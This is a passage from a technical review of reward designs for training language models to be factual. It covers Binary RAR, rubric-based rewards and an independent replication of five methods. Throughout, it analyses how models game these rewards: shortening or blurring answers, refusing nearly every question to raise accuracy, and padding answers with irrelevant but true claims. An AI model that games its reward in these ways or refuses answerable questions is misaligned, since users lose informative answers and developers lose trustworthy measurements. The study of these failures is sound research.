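2. Qwen3-32B reads the whole answer together with the passages. The reward is 0 if it finds a contradiction and 1 if it does not.

The checker judges the whole answer without splitting it into claims, and training ran two to four times faster than with a VeriScore reward. The checker's instructions are lenient. A statement that the passages don't mention counts as correct, and leaving something out is not an error. An answer can therefore pass if it invents a detail about an obscure person or only says "I don't know".

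The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The long answers are biographies and descriptions of other real-world subjects, many of them rare. The short-answer tests are GPQA and PopQA, a set of factual questions. The ten other tests cover instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding. One of them, Alpaca Eval, is scored by a win rate adjusted for length.

| Training | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Average of ten other tests | Alpaca Eval |
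|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 61.6 | 54.7 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by VeriScore | 53.4% | 57.2% | 61.2 | 53.0 |
| GRPO, general quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 60.6 | 55.0 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 59.6 | 42.2 |
| GRPO, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 62.2 | 53.9 |

Binary RAR reduced errors the most and slightly raised the average score on the other tests. With Qwen3-4B, unsupported claims also fell, from 66.2% to 37.7%, but the average score on the other tests fell slightly, from 58.7 to 58.2. The final test of long answers was stricter than the reward because it counted every claim that the evidence did not support, even if the evidence did not contradict it.

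The VeriScore reward also reduced errors in long answers, but the Alpaca Eval score of the model trained with it fell by 12.5 points. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that this model tended to write vaguer, more general text. Their VeriScore reward seems to have lacked the relevance term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added to their three-part reward to prevent this kind of loss. The comparison therefore shows that Binary RAR beats a plain precision reward, but not that it beats the three-part reward.

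### Correct claims and withheld answers

In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model must have left out mostly false claims rather than just stopping early. If it had cut its biographies to 13.6 claims of average accuracy, about 4 would have been correct. Opening claims may be somewhat more accurate than later ones, as they were for GPT-4o, but not by enough to double that number. It is unclear from the counts whether the 8.6 correct claims are as informative as the earlier 8.8.

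To find out whether the model had lost facts or could still produce them when it abstained, the researchers asked the short questions with two prompts. One allowed "I don't know", and the other required a best guess. The third row of the table is calculated from the published error and abstention rates.

| | PopQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Declined after training, when allowed to | 55.2% | 27.5% |
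| Correct, among questions attempted | 22.3% → 40.2% | 49.4% → 60.9% |
| Correct, among all questions | 20% → 18% | 49% → 44% |
| Correct, when forced to answer | 20.2% → 20.6% | 48.2% → 48.8% |

When allowed to decline, the trained model gave fewer correct answers than the original model, by about 2 percentage points on PopQA and 5 on GPQA. When forced to answer, it did as well as the original, so it had kept the knowledge but sometimes declined questions it could have answered. The test covers only short questions, not biographies.

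### The KL penalty and the stopping rule

The good results depended on the strength of the KL penalty. In a separate experiment, Chen, Asai and colleagues set the coefficient β to 0.001, and the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers that rarely contained errors. Its Alpaca Eval score also fell. With β at 0.003, the answers stayed informative. The model was probably Qwen3-4B, because the main run with Qwen3-8B used 0.001 without this problem. The experiment shows that a model can cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers if the penalty is too weak, although the researchers' lay summary for the later conference version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* says that models can't do this.

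They also stopped training whenever a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of the tests of other abilities. They reported results on the same tests, so a model that had lost a fifth of its coding ability would not have appeared in the results. The procedure therefore partly selected for the retention they found.

This rule probably accounts for only part of the result. With Binary RAR, no score on either model fell by more than about 4% of its starting value, and training typically ran for 2,000 steps. The researchers stopped the VeriScore runs after 1,000 steps to limit the damage, yet Qwen3-8B's Alpaca Eval score still ended 23% below its starting value. They seem not to have applied the 10% limit to that baseline. It is also unclear how Binary RAR would perform with longer training and no stopping rule.

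### Rubrics for what an answer should contain

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter all-or-nothing reward. Some of them had also carried out the mixed training on short and long answers. An answer scored 1 only if a judge model found no unsupported or contradicted sentences. Half of the 4,000 training prompts came with a document, and the judge had to mark a factual sentence as unsupported unless a clear passage in the document backed it up. The other half were WildChat requests without a document, for which the judge could rely on general knowledge.

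The researchers also wanted to know whether answers contained what the question called for, so they made a rubric for each one. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a checklist, and a third model merged the two, removed duplicates and kept at most 25 points. The rubric marks each point as required or optional. Its coverage score is

$$C=\begin{cases}0.8\,\dfrac{r_c}{r_t}, & r_c<r_t\\[2mm] 0.8+0.2\,\dfrac{o_c}{o_t}, & r_c=r_t\end{cases}$$

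where r_t and o_t are the numbers of required and optional points, and r_c and o_c are the numbers that the answer covers. With five required and four optional points, an answer that covers four required and all four optional points scores 0.64. One that covers all five required and only two optional points scores 0.90. If a rubric has no optional points, the highest score is 0.8.

*From Refuse to Richness* compares several rewards on Qwen3-4B and on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on text from its reasoning model R1. The figures for error-free answers, coverage and the number of factual sentences are averages over four tests of long factual answers. CL-bench is a set of tasks scored against checklists. The creative-writing prompts come from Arena-Hard, a collection of difficult requests, and the creative-writing score is the share of comparisons the model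 wins against a fixed opponent.

| Model and reward | Error-free answers | Coverage | Factual sentences | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.126 | 0.208 |
| Qwen, all-or-nothing | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Qwen, with detail and relevance | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.131 | 0.206 |
| Qwen, mixed | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
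| Qwen, rubric only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.159 | 0.376 |
| DeepSeek, untrained | 0.206 | 0.364 | 19.4 | 0.064 | 0.046 |
| DeepSeek, all-or-nothing | 0.512 | 0.163 | 8.6 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| DeepSeek, with detail and relevance | 0.496 | 0.223 | 8.9 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| DeepSeek, mixed | 0.382 | 0.461 | 17.8 | 0.095 | 0.058 |
| DeepSeek, rubric only | 0.149 | 0.528 | 34.5 | 0.092 | 0.056 |

The all-or-nothing reward nearly doubled Qwen's share of error-free answers, but coverage fell by about a quarter and creative-writing wins fell by almost half. DeepSeek's gains and losses were both larger. In early runs, its answers became much shorter within a few training steps, so the researchers added a fixed penalty of 0.2 for answers too short to judge. The losses in the table occurred despite this penalty.

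The rows labelled "with detail and relevance" use a version of the three-part reward in which the all-or-nothing score replaces precision. For DeepSeek, the main table and the detailed results by test give the same averages but swap the labels of this reward and the plain all-or-nothing reward, so one set of labels must be wrong. Whichever is right, both rewards cut DeepSeek's coverage by more than a third and its CL-bench score by more than half.

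### Where Qwen lost coverage

The detailed results for Qwen lead to a considerably different interpretation. The next table shows the average of the two judge models' verdicts on each test before and after training with the all-or-nothing reward. The questions in FACTS Grounding are about a supplied document.

| Test | Error-free answers | Coverage | Factual sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | 0.44 → 0.81 | 0.60 → 0.43 | 9.5 → 4.6 |
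| LongFact | 0.17 → 0.33 | 0.25 → 0.27 | 23.1 → 20.1 |
| Biographies, with reference text | 0.15 → 0.50 | 0.59 → 0.61 | 15.9 → 14.2 |
| Biographies, from memory | 0.10 → 0.01 | 0.39 → 0.04 | 15.4 → 8.1 |

About 70% of the fall in average coverage comes from biographies written from memory. On that test, Qwen's coverage fell to about 0.05 or less with every reward, even the one based only on rubric coverage, so the all-or-nothing rule can't be the cause. The starting value of 0.39 is also suspicious, since the untrained DeepSeek model, with twice as many parameters, scored only 0.05. Without this test, average coverage falls from 0.48 to 0.43, a much smaller drop than in the headline figures.

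The clearest loss is on FACTS Grounding, where the trained model wrote half as many factual sentences. On LongFact it wrote slightly fewer sentences, covered about as much of the rubric and gave twice as many error-free answers. This resembles the selective trimming that Binary RAR produced. The result for biographies with a reference text is uncertain, because coverage fell from 0.82 to 0.68 according to one judge and rose from 0.36 to 0.53 according to the other. DeepSeek's coverage fell on all four tests.

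The drop in creative writing is harder to interpret. Stories contain few facts to support, so the reward should have had little direct effect on them. Across Qwen's five rows, win rates broadly rise with the number of factual sentences in the models' other answers, and the rubric-only model, which was by far the least accurate, won most often. Judges often favour longer answers, and Wang, Yang and colleagues don't report a correction for length. The win rate may have dropped because the model learned to write less of everything.

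### The softer mixed reward

The mixed reward gives an answer partial credit even if one of its sentences fails:

$$R=0.5\,G+0.4\,C+0.1\,w$$

G is the all-or-nothing score, C is rubric coverage, and w is the relevance term from the three-part reward. Suppose a rubric has ten required points, each point takes one sentence, and each sentence has a 95% chance of being supported. Under the all-or-nothing reward, every additional sentence lowers the expected score. Under the mixed reward, a sentence that covers a required point adds 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.032 and subtracts at most 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, so including it raises the expected score. With 13 or more required points, each would add less than 0.025, and the first few sentences would slightly lower the expected score.

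The mixed reward was the only one in *From Refuse to Richness* that improved all four of error-free answers, coverage, CL-bench and creative writing on both models, compared with the untrained model. But it raised Qwen's share of error-free answers by only 6 points, compared with 20 for the all-or-nothing reward. The gain in coverage is partly expected, because coverage was both a training reward and a test. The gains on CL-bench and creative writing are better evidence that the rubrics helped more generally, although Qwen gained just one point on CL-bench. For DeepSeek, the detailed results imply a share of error-free answers of 0.45, not 0.38, which would make the mixed reward look better.

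### How a pass-or-fail reward can still shorten answers

The objective with a KL penalty has an exact solution. If training could give every possible answer any probability, the best policy would be

$$p^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;p_0(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where p_0 is the starting model, r is the reward, and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short proof. For a single prompt, the derivative of the objective with respect to the probability of answer y must be zero at the best policy, which gives

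$$r(y)-\beta\Big(\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}+1\Big)+c=0$$

The number c comes from the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for p(y) gives the formula above.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues use this solution in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025) to compare pairs of answers:

$$\frac{p^{*}(y_1)}{p^{*}(y_2)}=\frac{p_0(y_1)}{p_0(y_2)}\;e^{\,(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$$

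If two answers earn the same reward, the last factor is 1 and their relative odds don't change, whatever the value of β. If the rewards differ by 0.1 and β is 0.001, the odds of the higher-scoring answer relative to the other are multiplied by more than 10⁴³. Training on a continuous score such as VeriScore therefore strongly favours any stylistic habit that raises the score slightly. With a pass-or-fail reward, a vague correct answer gains nothing over a detailed correct one. This is the best theoretical argument for Binary RAR, and the abstract of the conference version makes the same point when it states that the method preserves the distribution of error-free answers.

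An all-or-nothing reward still favors short answers, even though it treats all error-free answers equally, because long answers are less likely to be error-free. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with n claims is error-free with probability 0.95ⁿ. That is 60% for 10 claims and 13% for 40. Suppose the starting model writes answers of these two lengths equally often. If training removes every answer that contains an error and keeps the rest in their original proportions, 82% of the remaining answers have 10 claims, and the average length falls from 25 claims to about 15.

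The same arithmetic shows how a model can shorten its answers without losing much correct content. Suppose that 35 of the 40 claims each have a 99% chance of being correct and the other five each have only a 65% chance. The whole answer passes 8% of the time. Dropping the five doubtful claims raises this to 70%, while dropping five of the safe ones raises it only to 9%. If a model can tell which of its claims are doubtful, an all-or-nothing reward strongly favors leaving those out. Qwen3-8B's biographies, with 16 fewer claims but almost as many correct ones, fit this pattern.

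The formula does not explain why β mattered so much in the KL experiment. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out which β gives the ideal policy a chosen pass rate μ, when a share A of the starting model's answers pass:

$$\beta=\frac{1}{\ln\dfrac{\mu}{1-\mu}+\ln\dfrac{1-A}{A}}$$

Raising the pass rate from 10% to 90% requires a β of about 0.23. With β at 0.003 or 0.001, the ideal policy would almost never write a failing answer, so the two settings would look the same. Their results differed in the experiment, so real training must produce a policy that differs from the ideal one.

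Dymetman's explanation is that a language model can easily learn to repeat one passing answer but may be unable to keep all passing answers in their original proportions. When β is small, a slightly higher pass rate outweighs any loss of variety. He demonstrated this with a toy model that writes sequences of three symbols, which pass if the first and last symbols match. The model's third symbol could depend only on the second. With β at 0.2, 97% of its output consisted of three of the nine passing sequences, and with β at 0.1, 97% was a single sequence. He describes the general argument as a prediction, not a proof. It may explain why a weak penalty could lead to very short answers, since these pass reliably and are easy to learn.

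### Comparing the two studies

| | Binary RAR | *From Refuse to Richness* |
|---|---|---|
| An answer fails if | The checker finds a contradiction | Any sentence is unsupported or contradicted |
| Training prompts | WildChat requests with checkable facts | Half with a supplied document, half WildChat requests |
| KL coefficient | 0.001 (8B), 0.003 (4B) | None listed |
| Stopping rule | A loss of over 10% on any test of other abilities | None reported |
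| Tests beyond accuracy | Chat, instructions, knowledge, reasoning, coding | Rubric coverage, checklist tasks, creative writing |

The definition of an error is probably the most important difference. In Song and colleagues' sample, search results supported 55% of claims and contradicted only 2.8%. If claims failed independently at these rates, a 10-claim answer would pass a test for contradictions 75% of the time and a 40-claim answer 32% of the time. If every claim needed support, the 10-claim answer would pass 0.25% of the time and the 40-claim answer almost never. Supplied documents make support much easier to find, and the untrained Qwen model already passed 44% of the time on FACTS Grounding. Still, adding a true sentence clearly puts the reward at greater risk under a stricter rule.

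Qwen's losses fit this explanation. Its coverage fell most clearly on FACTS Grounding, where only the supplied document counts as support, and not on LongFact, where the judge could rely on general knowledge. DeepSeek fits less well because it lost coverage on LongFact too. A lenient rule also seems to help only when combined with a single verdict on the whole answer. When Chen, Asai and colleagues rewarded the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict, the model wrote true but less relevant statements and its Alpaca Eval score fell.

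The other leading explanation for the different results is the KL penalty. Even Binary RAR produced uninformative answers when the penalty was a third as strong. Wang, Yang and colleagues may have used no penalty, judging by their list of settings, in which case the pressure towards short answers would have been even greater. Their learning rate was also three times as high, so each training step could change the model more.

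A fall in creative-writing score from 0.208 to 0.108 would have far exceeded the 10% limit in the first study's stopping rule, but that study had no creative-writing test, and its other scores never came close to the limit. The training prompts could also have contributed. The first study kept only requests with checkable facts. The second doesn't report filtering its WildChat requests this way, so its judge may sometimes have penalised unsupported sentences in stories or advice.

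The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. The first study did not measure rubric coverage, and its scores on both Alpaca Eval and Arena-Hard included corrections for length or style, which help a model that has learned to write less. On Alpaca Eval, Qwen3-8B's uncorrected win rate barely changed, from 59.4% before training to 59.3% after, so the correction did not hide a loss there. The second study did not test mathematics, coding or forced answers, and its models may have kept those abilities.

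Researchers could find out most easily, without any new training, by running the rubric and creative-writing tests on the Qwen3-4B model that Chen, Asai and colleagues trained. If that model turned out to have lost as much as the one in the second study, the tests would explain the difference in results.

If it had not, four training runs could help distinguish between the two leading explanations. All four would start from Qwen3-4B and use the same prompts, learning rate and number of steps, with no stopping rule. Two lenient runs would fail an answer only for a contradiction, and two strict runs would fail it for any unsupported sentence. In each pair, one run would have a KL coefficient of 0.003 and the other would have no KL penalty. If only the two strict runs lost coverage, the stricter definition of an error would be responsible. If only the two runs without a penalty lost coverage,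 the lack of a penalty would be responsible. If only the strict run without a penalty lost coverage, the loss would require both conditions.

However, the same β does not keep a model equally close to its starting point under both rules. As β shrinks, the KL divergence between the ideal policy and the starting model approaches −ln A, which is 0.7 if half of the original answers pass and 3.0 if only 5% do. A strict rule fails more of the original answers and so moves the model further. Researchers would need to report this distance for each run, because Shenfeld and colleagues found that models forgot more the further their answers had moved. Each run would also need to be repeated several times, since neither study gives error margins in its main results.

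## Five methods reproduced on one benchmark

Most of the gains described so far were reported by the teams that designed the methods, each using its own starting model, training data, test questions and checker. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026) independently attempts to reproduce five methods. It first rebuilds each method in its original setup, then applies each one to the same starting model and scores the results on the same tests. The five are FLAME, which trains a model on its own answers and on pairs ranked by accuracy; FactGRPO, the replication's name for Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' three-part reward; FactAlign; KnowRL; and FAITH.

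### FactAlign, KnowRL and FAITH

*FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) applies KTO to whole answers and to single sentences. An answer counts as desirable if its F1@100 is above 0.75, and a sentence only if the checker finds support for every claim in it. Training runs for three rounds, each with new answers from the updated model, and includes general preference data. Refusals get no special treatment, but an answer without claims has an F1@100 of zero, so it counts as undesirable. The F1@100 of the small model gemma-2b rose from 0.617 to 0.865. Its precision rose by only 2 percentage points, while its claims per answer doubled from 67 to 135. If calculated from these averages, F1@50 would have risen only from 0.87 to 0.89.

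*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trains reasoning models on short questions with known answers. The model first imitates worked examples (a "cold start") and then trains with GRPO. A correct answer earns 2, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1, with a further point added or subtracted for the format. A wrong answer can recover up to 1 point for claims in its reasoning that Wikipedia supports, with full credit at 15 such claims. In the first version of the paper, refusals scored −1, the same as wrong answers.

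*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also trains on short questions. The model answers each question six times. It counts as having the knowledge if any answer matches the reference, and as "honest" if all six answers mean the same thing. The researchers describe the resulting state in words in the prompt, train the model to imitate the reference answers, and then continue with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older form of online reinforcement learning. At test time, a second model predicts the state and a third corrects the answer using retrieved passages. One of the two test measures, truthfulness, gives credit for refusing questions that the model can't answer.

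However, the reward gives the model little reason to refuse. It is a number between −2 and 2 that depends on the state, plus 1 if the answer is correct. The state is a property of the question, so every answer to that question gets the same number, and a refusal earns no more than a wrong guess.

### Results in the original setups

| Method and measure | Published | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, biography score | 47.9 | 54.2 |
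| FLAME, win rate against ordinary training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, released Llama-3 model, change in F1@100 | +7.3 | +2.7 |
| FactAlign, retrained gemma-2b, change in F1@100 | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released model, SimpleQA accuracy without refusals | 1.92% → 4.56% | 2.00% → 5.71% |
| FactGRPO, biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FAITH, change in precision from PPO | +1.2 | +0.3 |

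FLAME's biography score was higher in the reproduction than in the published results, but the score of the model with ordinary training rose more, from 42.3 to 51.6. FLAME's gain over ordinary training therefore shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. On the FAVA questions, where Lin and colleagues reported a gain of 6 points, FLAME scored slightly below ordinary training.

The lower win rate contradicts the claim that FLAME improves accuracy without reducing helpfulness, but the replication team had to substitute several components. Lin and colleagues never released their reward models, so the team had a 70-billion-parameter model judge its own answers. The team also used a newer version of GPT-4 Turbo as the test judge, because the original version is no longer available.

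The reward models cannot be the whole explanation, because FLAME already trailed the ordinary model after the first stage of training, which doesn't use them. After that stage, FLAME won 19.3% of comparisons with the fully trained ordinary model, while the ordinary first-stage model won 26.1%. The published figures were 29.1% for FLAME and 27.1% for the ordinary first-stage model. FLAME may have trailed partly because the replication's first-stage data for it left out the examples of judging answers that the original mixture included.

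### FactAlign with and without general data

FactAlign's released Llama-3 model provides some of the best evidence for any of the five methods. The replication team compared it with its starting model on 190 LongFact prompts, using the same judge and search tool for both.

| | Starting model | FactAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 46.0 | 45.2 |
| Supported claims | 30.5 | 32.4 |
| Unsupported claims | 14.7 | 12.0 |
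| Precision | 67.5% | 73.0% |

The model made almost the same number of claims and got more of them right, so shorter answers can't explain the gain. Precision rose by 5.5 points, close to the 6.6 that Huang and Chen reported. Their larger gain in F1@100 came from answers with more than 120 claims. The replicated gain in F1@100 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 4.2 points. It was about the same size when the team replaced web search with Wikipedia.

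The failed retraining is weaker evidence against FactAlign than it looks, because the replication team left out the general preference data when they trained gemma-2b for three rounds. Huang and Chen had already tried one round without those data and found that the model overfitted and often repeated itself. Its F1@100 fell from 61.7 to 61.3. The replication therefore confirms that FactAlign doesn't work without the general data, but the team didn't retrain the version that had succeeded.

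Its retrained model repeated a sentence three or more times in 19% of answers, down from 33%, and the average answer shrank from 705 to 593 words. But the number of claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0, and unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones.

### KnowRL's gain on SimpleQA

KnowRL's released model reproduced the published rise in accuracy on SimpleQA by refusing almost every question. On 500 questions, refusals went from 10.2% to 93.0%, and correct answers fell from nine to two. The score leaves out refusals, so it rose from 2.0% (9 of 449) to 5.7% (2 of 35). With one fewer correct answer, it would have been 2.9%.

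Ren and colleagues' 2026 results show a milder form of the same effect. The last column is what remains after subtracting refusals and wrong answers.

| SimpleQA | Refused | Wrong | Correct, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.3% | 78.0% | 1.7% |
| KnowRL | 40.7% | 57.7% | 1.7% |
| KnowRL with −1 for refusing | 20.3% | 78.7% | 1.0% |

KnowRL's accuracy on attempted questions rose from 2.1% to 2.8% because it gave fewer wrong answers. That is useful, but the model answered no more questions correctly, so it had not learned more facts or become better at recalling them. With five answers per question, the correct share fell from 3.2% to 2.8%. The released model's refusal rate of 93% is more than double the published rate, and neither paper explains the difference.

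The reward makes refusing attractive. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p and earns a credit f, between 0 and 1, for its reasoning when it is wrong. Leaving out the format point, answering is better than refusing if

$$2p+(1-p)(f-1)>1,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{2-f}{3-f}$$

With no credit for reasoning, the model should answer only if it is more than two-thirds likely to be right. With full credit, the threshold falls to one half. These models are right on only a few percent of SimpleQA questions, so refusing nearly all of them is close to the best policy.

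Training was unstable in four of the replication team's own runs, with refusals reaching 97% to 100% in the last fifth of training. Two of these runs used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the published one, and the other two used the published settings without the cold start. Refusals stayed at about 0.2% in a fifth run, which used the cold start and the published learning rate.

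The cold start had already cut refusals on 300 questions from 22.7% to 3.7%. This may have protected the model, since GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model produces. The team also found that the released code left out a marker at the start of the reasoning, and that this omission hid more than half of the claims from the fact checker. Adding the marker did not prevent the model from refusing.

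### FactGRPO and FAITH

The FactGRPO run was too short to test the published result. The team trained for 400 steps instead of about 3,700 and predicted that the gain would be far smaller. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on the factual instructions from Alpaca Eval, compared with published gains of 21.2 and 19.5. The number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 on biographies and from 20.0 to 18.1 on the Alpaca Eval instructions. The average reward barely rose, from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80.

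The first run omitted the relevance term by mistake. A second run included it and gave nearly the same results, so the team used the second run on the common benchmark.

The FAITH replication covered four of the five stages, omitting retrieval. PPO used about 10,000 of the 94,000 training questions. On questions the model was predicted to know, it raised precision by 1.4 points on one dataset and 0.5 on another, close to the published gains, but it made no real improvement on the other two datasets.

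However, PPO accounts for only a small part of FAITH's published improvement. In the original Llama-3 results on three datasets, plain imitation reached an average precision of 61.5%, and imitation with the knowledge state in the prompt reached 72.3%. PPO then raised it to 73.8%, and retrieval raised it to 74.3%. On the replication's common benchmark, including the predicted knowledge state in the prompt lowered the imitation-trained model's accuracy from 5.5% to 4.6% on SimpleQA and from 19.2% to 16.5% on TruthfulQA. The replication used different questions and a different measure from the original, but its results show no sign of an 11-point benefit from the knowledge state.

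FAITH also almost never refused, although the second model classified 17% to 56% of the questions in each dataset as unknown. The reward and the training examples make this unsurprising, because the examples contain reference answers and no refusals.

### The common benchmark

To compare the five methods directly, the replication team applied each to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. They tested long answers on 495 biographies and 253 factual instructions from Alpaca Eval, and checked them with VeriScore. GPT-4o graded the short answers.

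The next table gives the results for biographies. The last two columns exclude supported claims that do not address the prompt, a step the researchers call relevance filtering.

| Model | Claims | Precision | Precision, filtered | F1@20, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
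| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

Only two improvements over the untrained model were statistically significant. One is FAITH's filtered precision, which comes from answers of about three words with an average of 0.4 supported claims. The other is FactGRPO's filtered F1@20, which rose by 0.017, but this gain is not significant if K is 23 instead of 20. KnowRL's precision fell significantly, by 7 points. On the Alpaca Eval instructions, only FAITH's precision changed significantly, falling to 10.1%.

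The short-answer results differ much more. The wrong-answer rates below are calculated from the published accuracy and refusal rates, and the remaining responses are refusals.

| Model | TruthfulQA, correct | TruthfulQA, wrong | SimpleQA, correct | SimpleQA, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.6% | 47.6% | 3.4% | 15.4% |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 46.8% | 3.2% | 11.7% |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 15.5% |
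| KnowRL | 40.3% | 47.3% | 3.2% | 14.6% |
| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 40.1% | 5.2% | 53.4% |
| FAITH | 17.0% | 80.1% | 4.9% | 95.1% |

FAITH lost about 25 points on TruthfulQA and FactGRPO about 18. Much of FactGRPO's loss came from refusing more often (36.8% of questions, up from 10.8%), but its accuracy on the questions it attempted also fell, from 46.6% to 36.6%. On SimpleQA, it refused half as often as the untrained model. Its correct answers rose by less than 2 points, while its wrong answers more than tripled. Even so, it had the highest combined score on SimpleQA, because that score averages accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones and has no separate penalty for wrong answers.

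The large losses on TruthfulQA came from the imitation stage, not from reinforcement learning. After imitation alone, FactGRPO was already at 23.6% and FAITH at 16.5%. FactGRPO's GRPO stage then turned 38 wrong answers into right ones and 42 right answers into wrong ones, which is about what chance would produce. The imitation stage taught the model a long reasoning format that carried over badly to short questions. Its SimpleQA answers were almost five times as long as the untrained model's, and fewer than 1% of its TruthfulQA answers followed the required format.

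FAITH's short answers have the same origin. Its biographies shrank from 274 words to 3 during imitation and stayed at 3 after PPO. The reward model also accepts an answer that contains only part of the reference answer, so it didn't reward the model for writing more.

### Irrelevant claims and reward hacking

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* concludes that the rewards favor length, format or brevity, and that models exploit this. The clearest examples come from the first FactGRPO run. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. VeriScore rated nearly all of these claims as supported, so the factual term of the reward was 0.93. Across the biographies, answers with more irrelevant claims tended to receive higher rewards.

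This shows that the reward has a loophole, but there is only weak evidence that training taught the model to use it. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims, which was at the bottom of the range for methods that write long answers; the highest share was 46%. Judging by average claim counts, FactGRPO made 1.1 such claims per biography, compared with 1.4 for the untrained model. On the Alpaca Eval instructions, the number rose slightly, from 4.0 to 4.4.

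Reward hacking also requires the reward to go up, and in most of these runs it barely did. The replication team scored every model's answers with every method's reward. On FLAME's reward, the untrained model scored higher than FLAME's own model. On KnowRL's reward, the untrained model and KnowRL's model scored about the same. FactGRPO's model did score higher than the others on its own reward, but only because the other models didn't use its format. The exception was FactAlign, whose reward rose significantly while its precision on the long-answer tests did not improve.

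Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that the risk was real when they trained without the relevance term. But a training run with a flat reward cannot show how a model behaves once it has learned to raise the reward.

### How much the scores depend on the measurement

Excluding FAITH, relevance filtering lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on the Alpaca Eval instructions. These drops are probably overestimates. Two of the researchers labeled 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic labels. On the claims where they agreed, the model that judged relevance was correct on 99% of those it kept but only 55% of those it removed. If the 55% rate applies generally, the real drops are about half as large.

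The same audit found that VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected. At those rates, a measured precision of 35% would correspond to an actual precision of about 57%. This correction is rough because the sample mixed two kinds of prompt and contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims. The people who judged whether web evidence supported the claims also disagreed with each other on 22% of them.

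The replication team measured how much the choice of K matters by rescoring the same biographies with K set to the median number of claims from several groups of models.

| K | Untrained | FactGRPO | KnowRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.442 | 0.464 | 0.421 |
| 14 | 0.398 | 0.430 | 0.378 |
| 20 | 0.371 | 0.399 | 0.350 |
| 29 | 0.331 | 0.347 | 0.311 |

K fell to 5 when the group of twelve models included five versions of FAITH, whose answers were very short. Every F1@K in the table changed by more than 0.1 between the lowest and highest K, but the three models kept their order. The choice of K therefore matters most when comparing scores from different papers.

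Answers without checkable claims can affect a score even more. FAITH's precision on the Alpaca Eval instructions is 0.101 if these answers count as zero and 0.781 if they are left out. The ratio of the two figures implies that only about 13% of FAITH's answers contained a claim that VeriScore could check.

The evidence source can also change the ranking. When the team checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that write long answers. The article supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. FactGRPO moved from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it, and FLAME also moved ahead.

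Grading short answers with the open model gpt-oss-120b instead of GPT-4o changed up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA. Measured accuracy rose to 46.6% for the untrained model, 29.4% for FactGRPO and 18.6% for FAITH, so both trained models still scored far below the untrained one. Splitting answers into claims also adds noise. When VeriScore scored the same answers twice, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

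### How fair the common test was

The common benchmark gives every method the same starting model and tests, but it also changes the methods. FLAME depends on a model learning from its own answers, but here Llama-3.1 8B learned from answers written by Llama-2 70B and by humans. This removes the feature that Lin and colleagues considered most important in FLAME's first stage.

KnowRL was designed for models that mark where their reasoning begins and ends. On open-ended prompts, Llama-3.1 never produced these markers, and the fact checker looked up Wikipedia pages by titles that the prompts didn't contain, so two of the three parts of the reward provided no useful signal. Dong and colleagues define FAITH's task as short answers to factual questions, so its one-word biographies are a serious side effect rather than a failure at that task. The replication team considers long answers within FAITH's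 scope because the paper presents it as a general way to improve factuality.

Training was also lighter than in some of the original papers. FactGRPO was trained for 11% of the published number of steps and with rank-32 adapters, whereas the original updated all the weights. An adapter's rank sets how many weights it adds, and a low rank limits how far the model can change. Using adapters matters less for KnowRL and FAITH, whose original papers also used them. The team trained each method only once, so another run might give somewhat different results.

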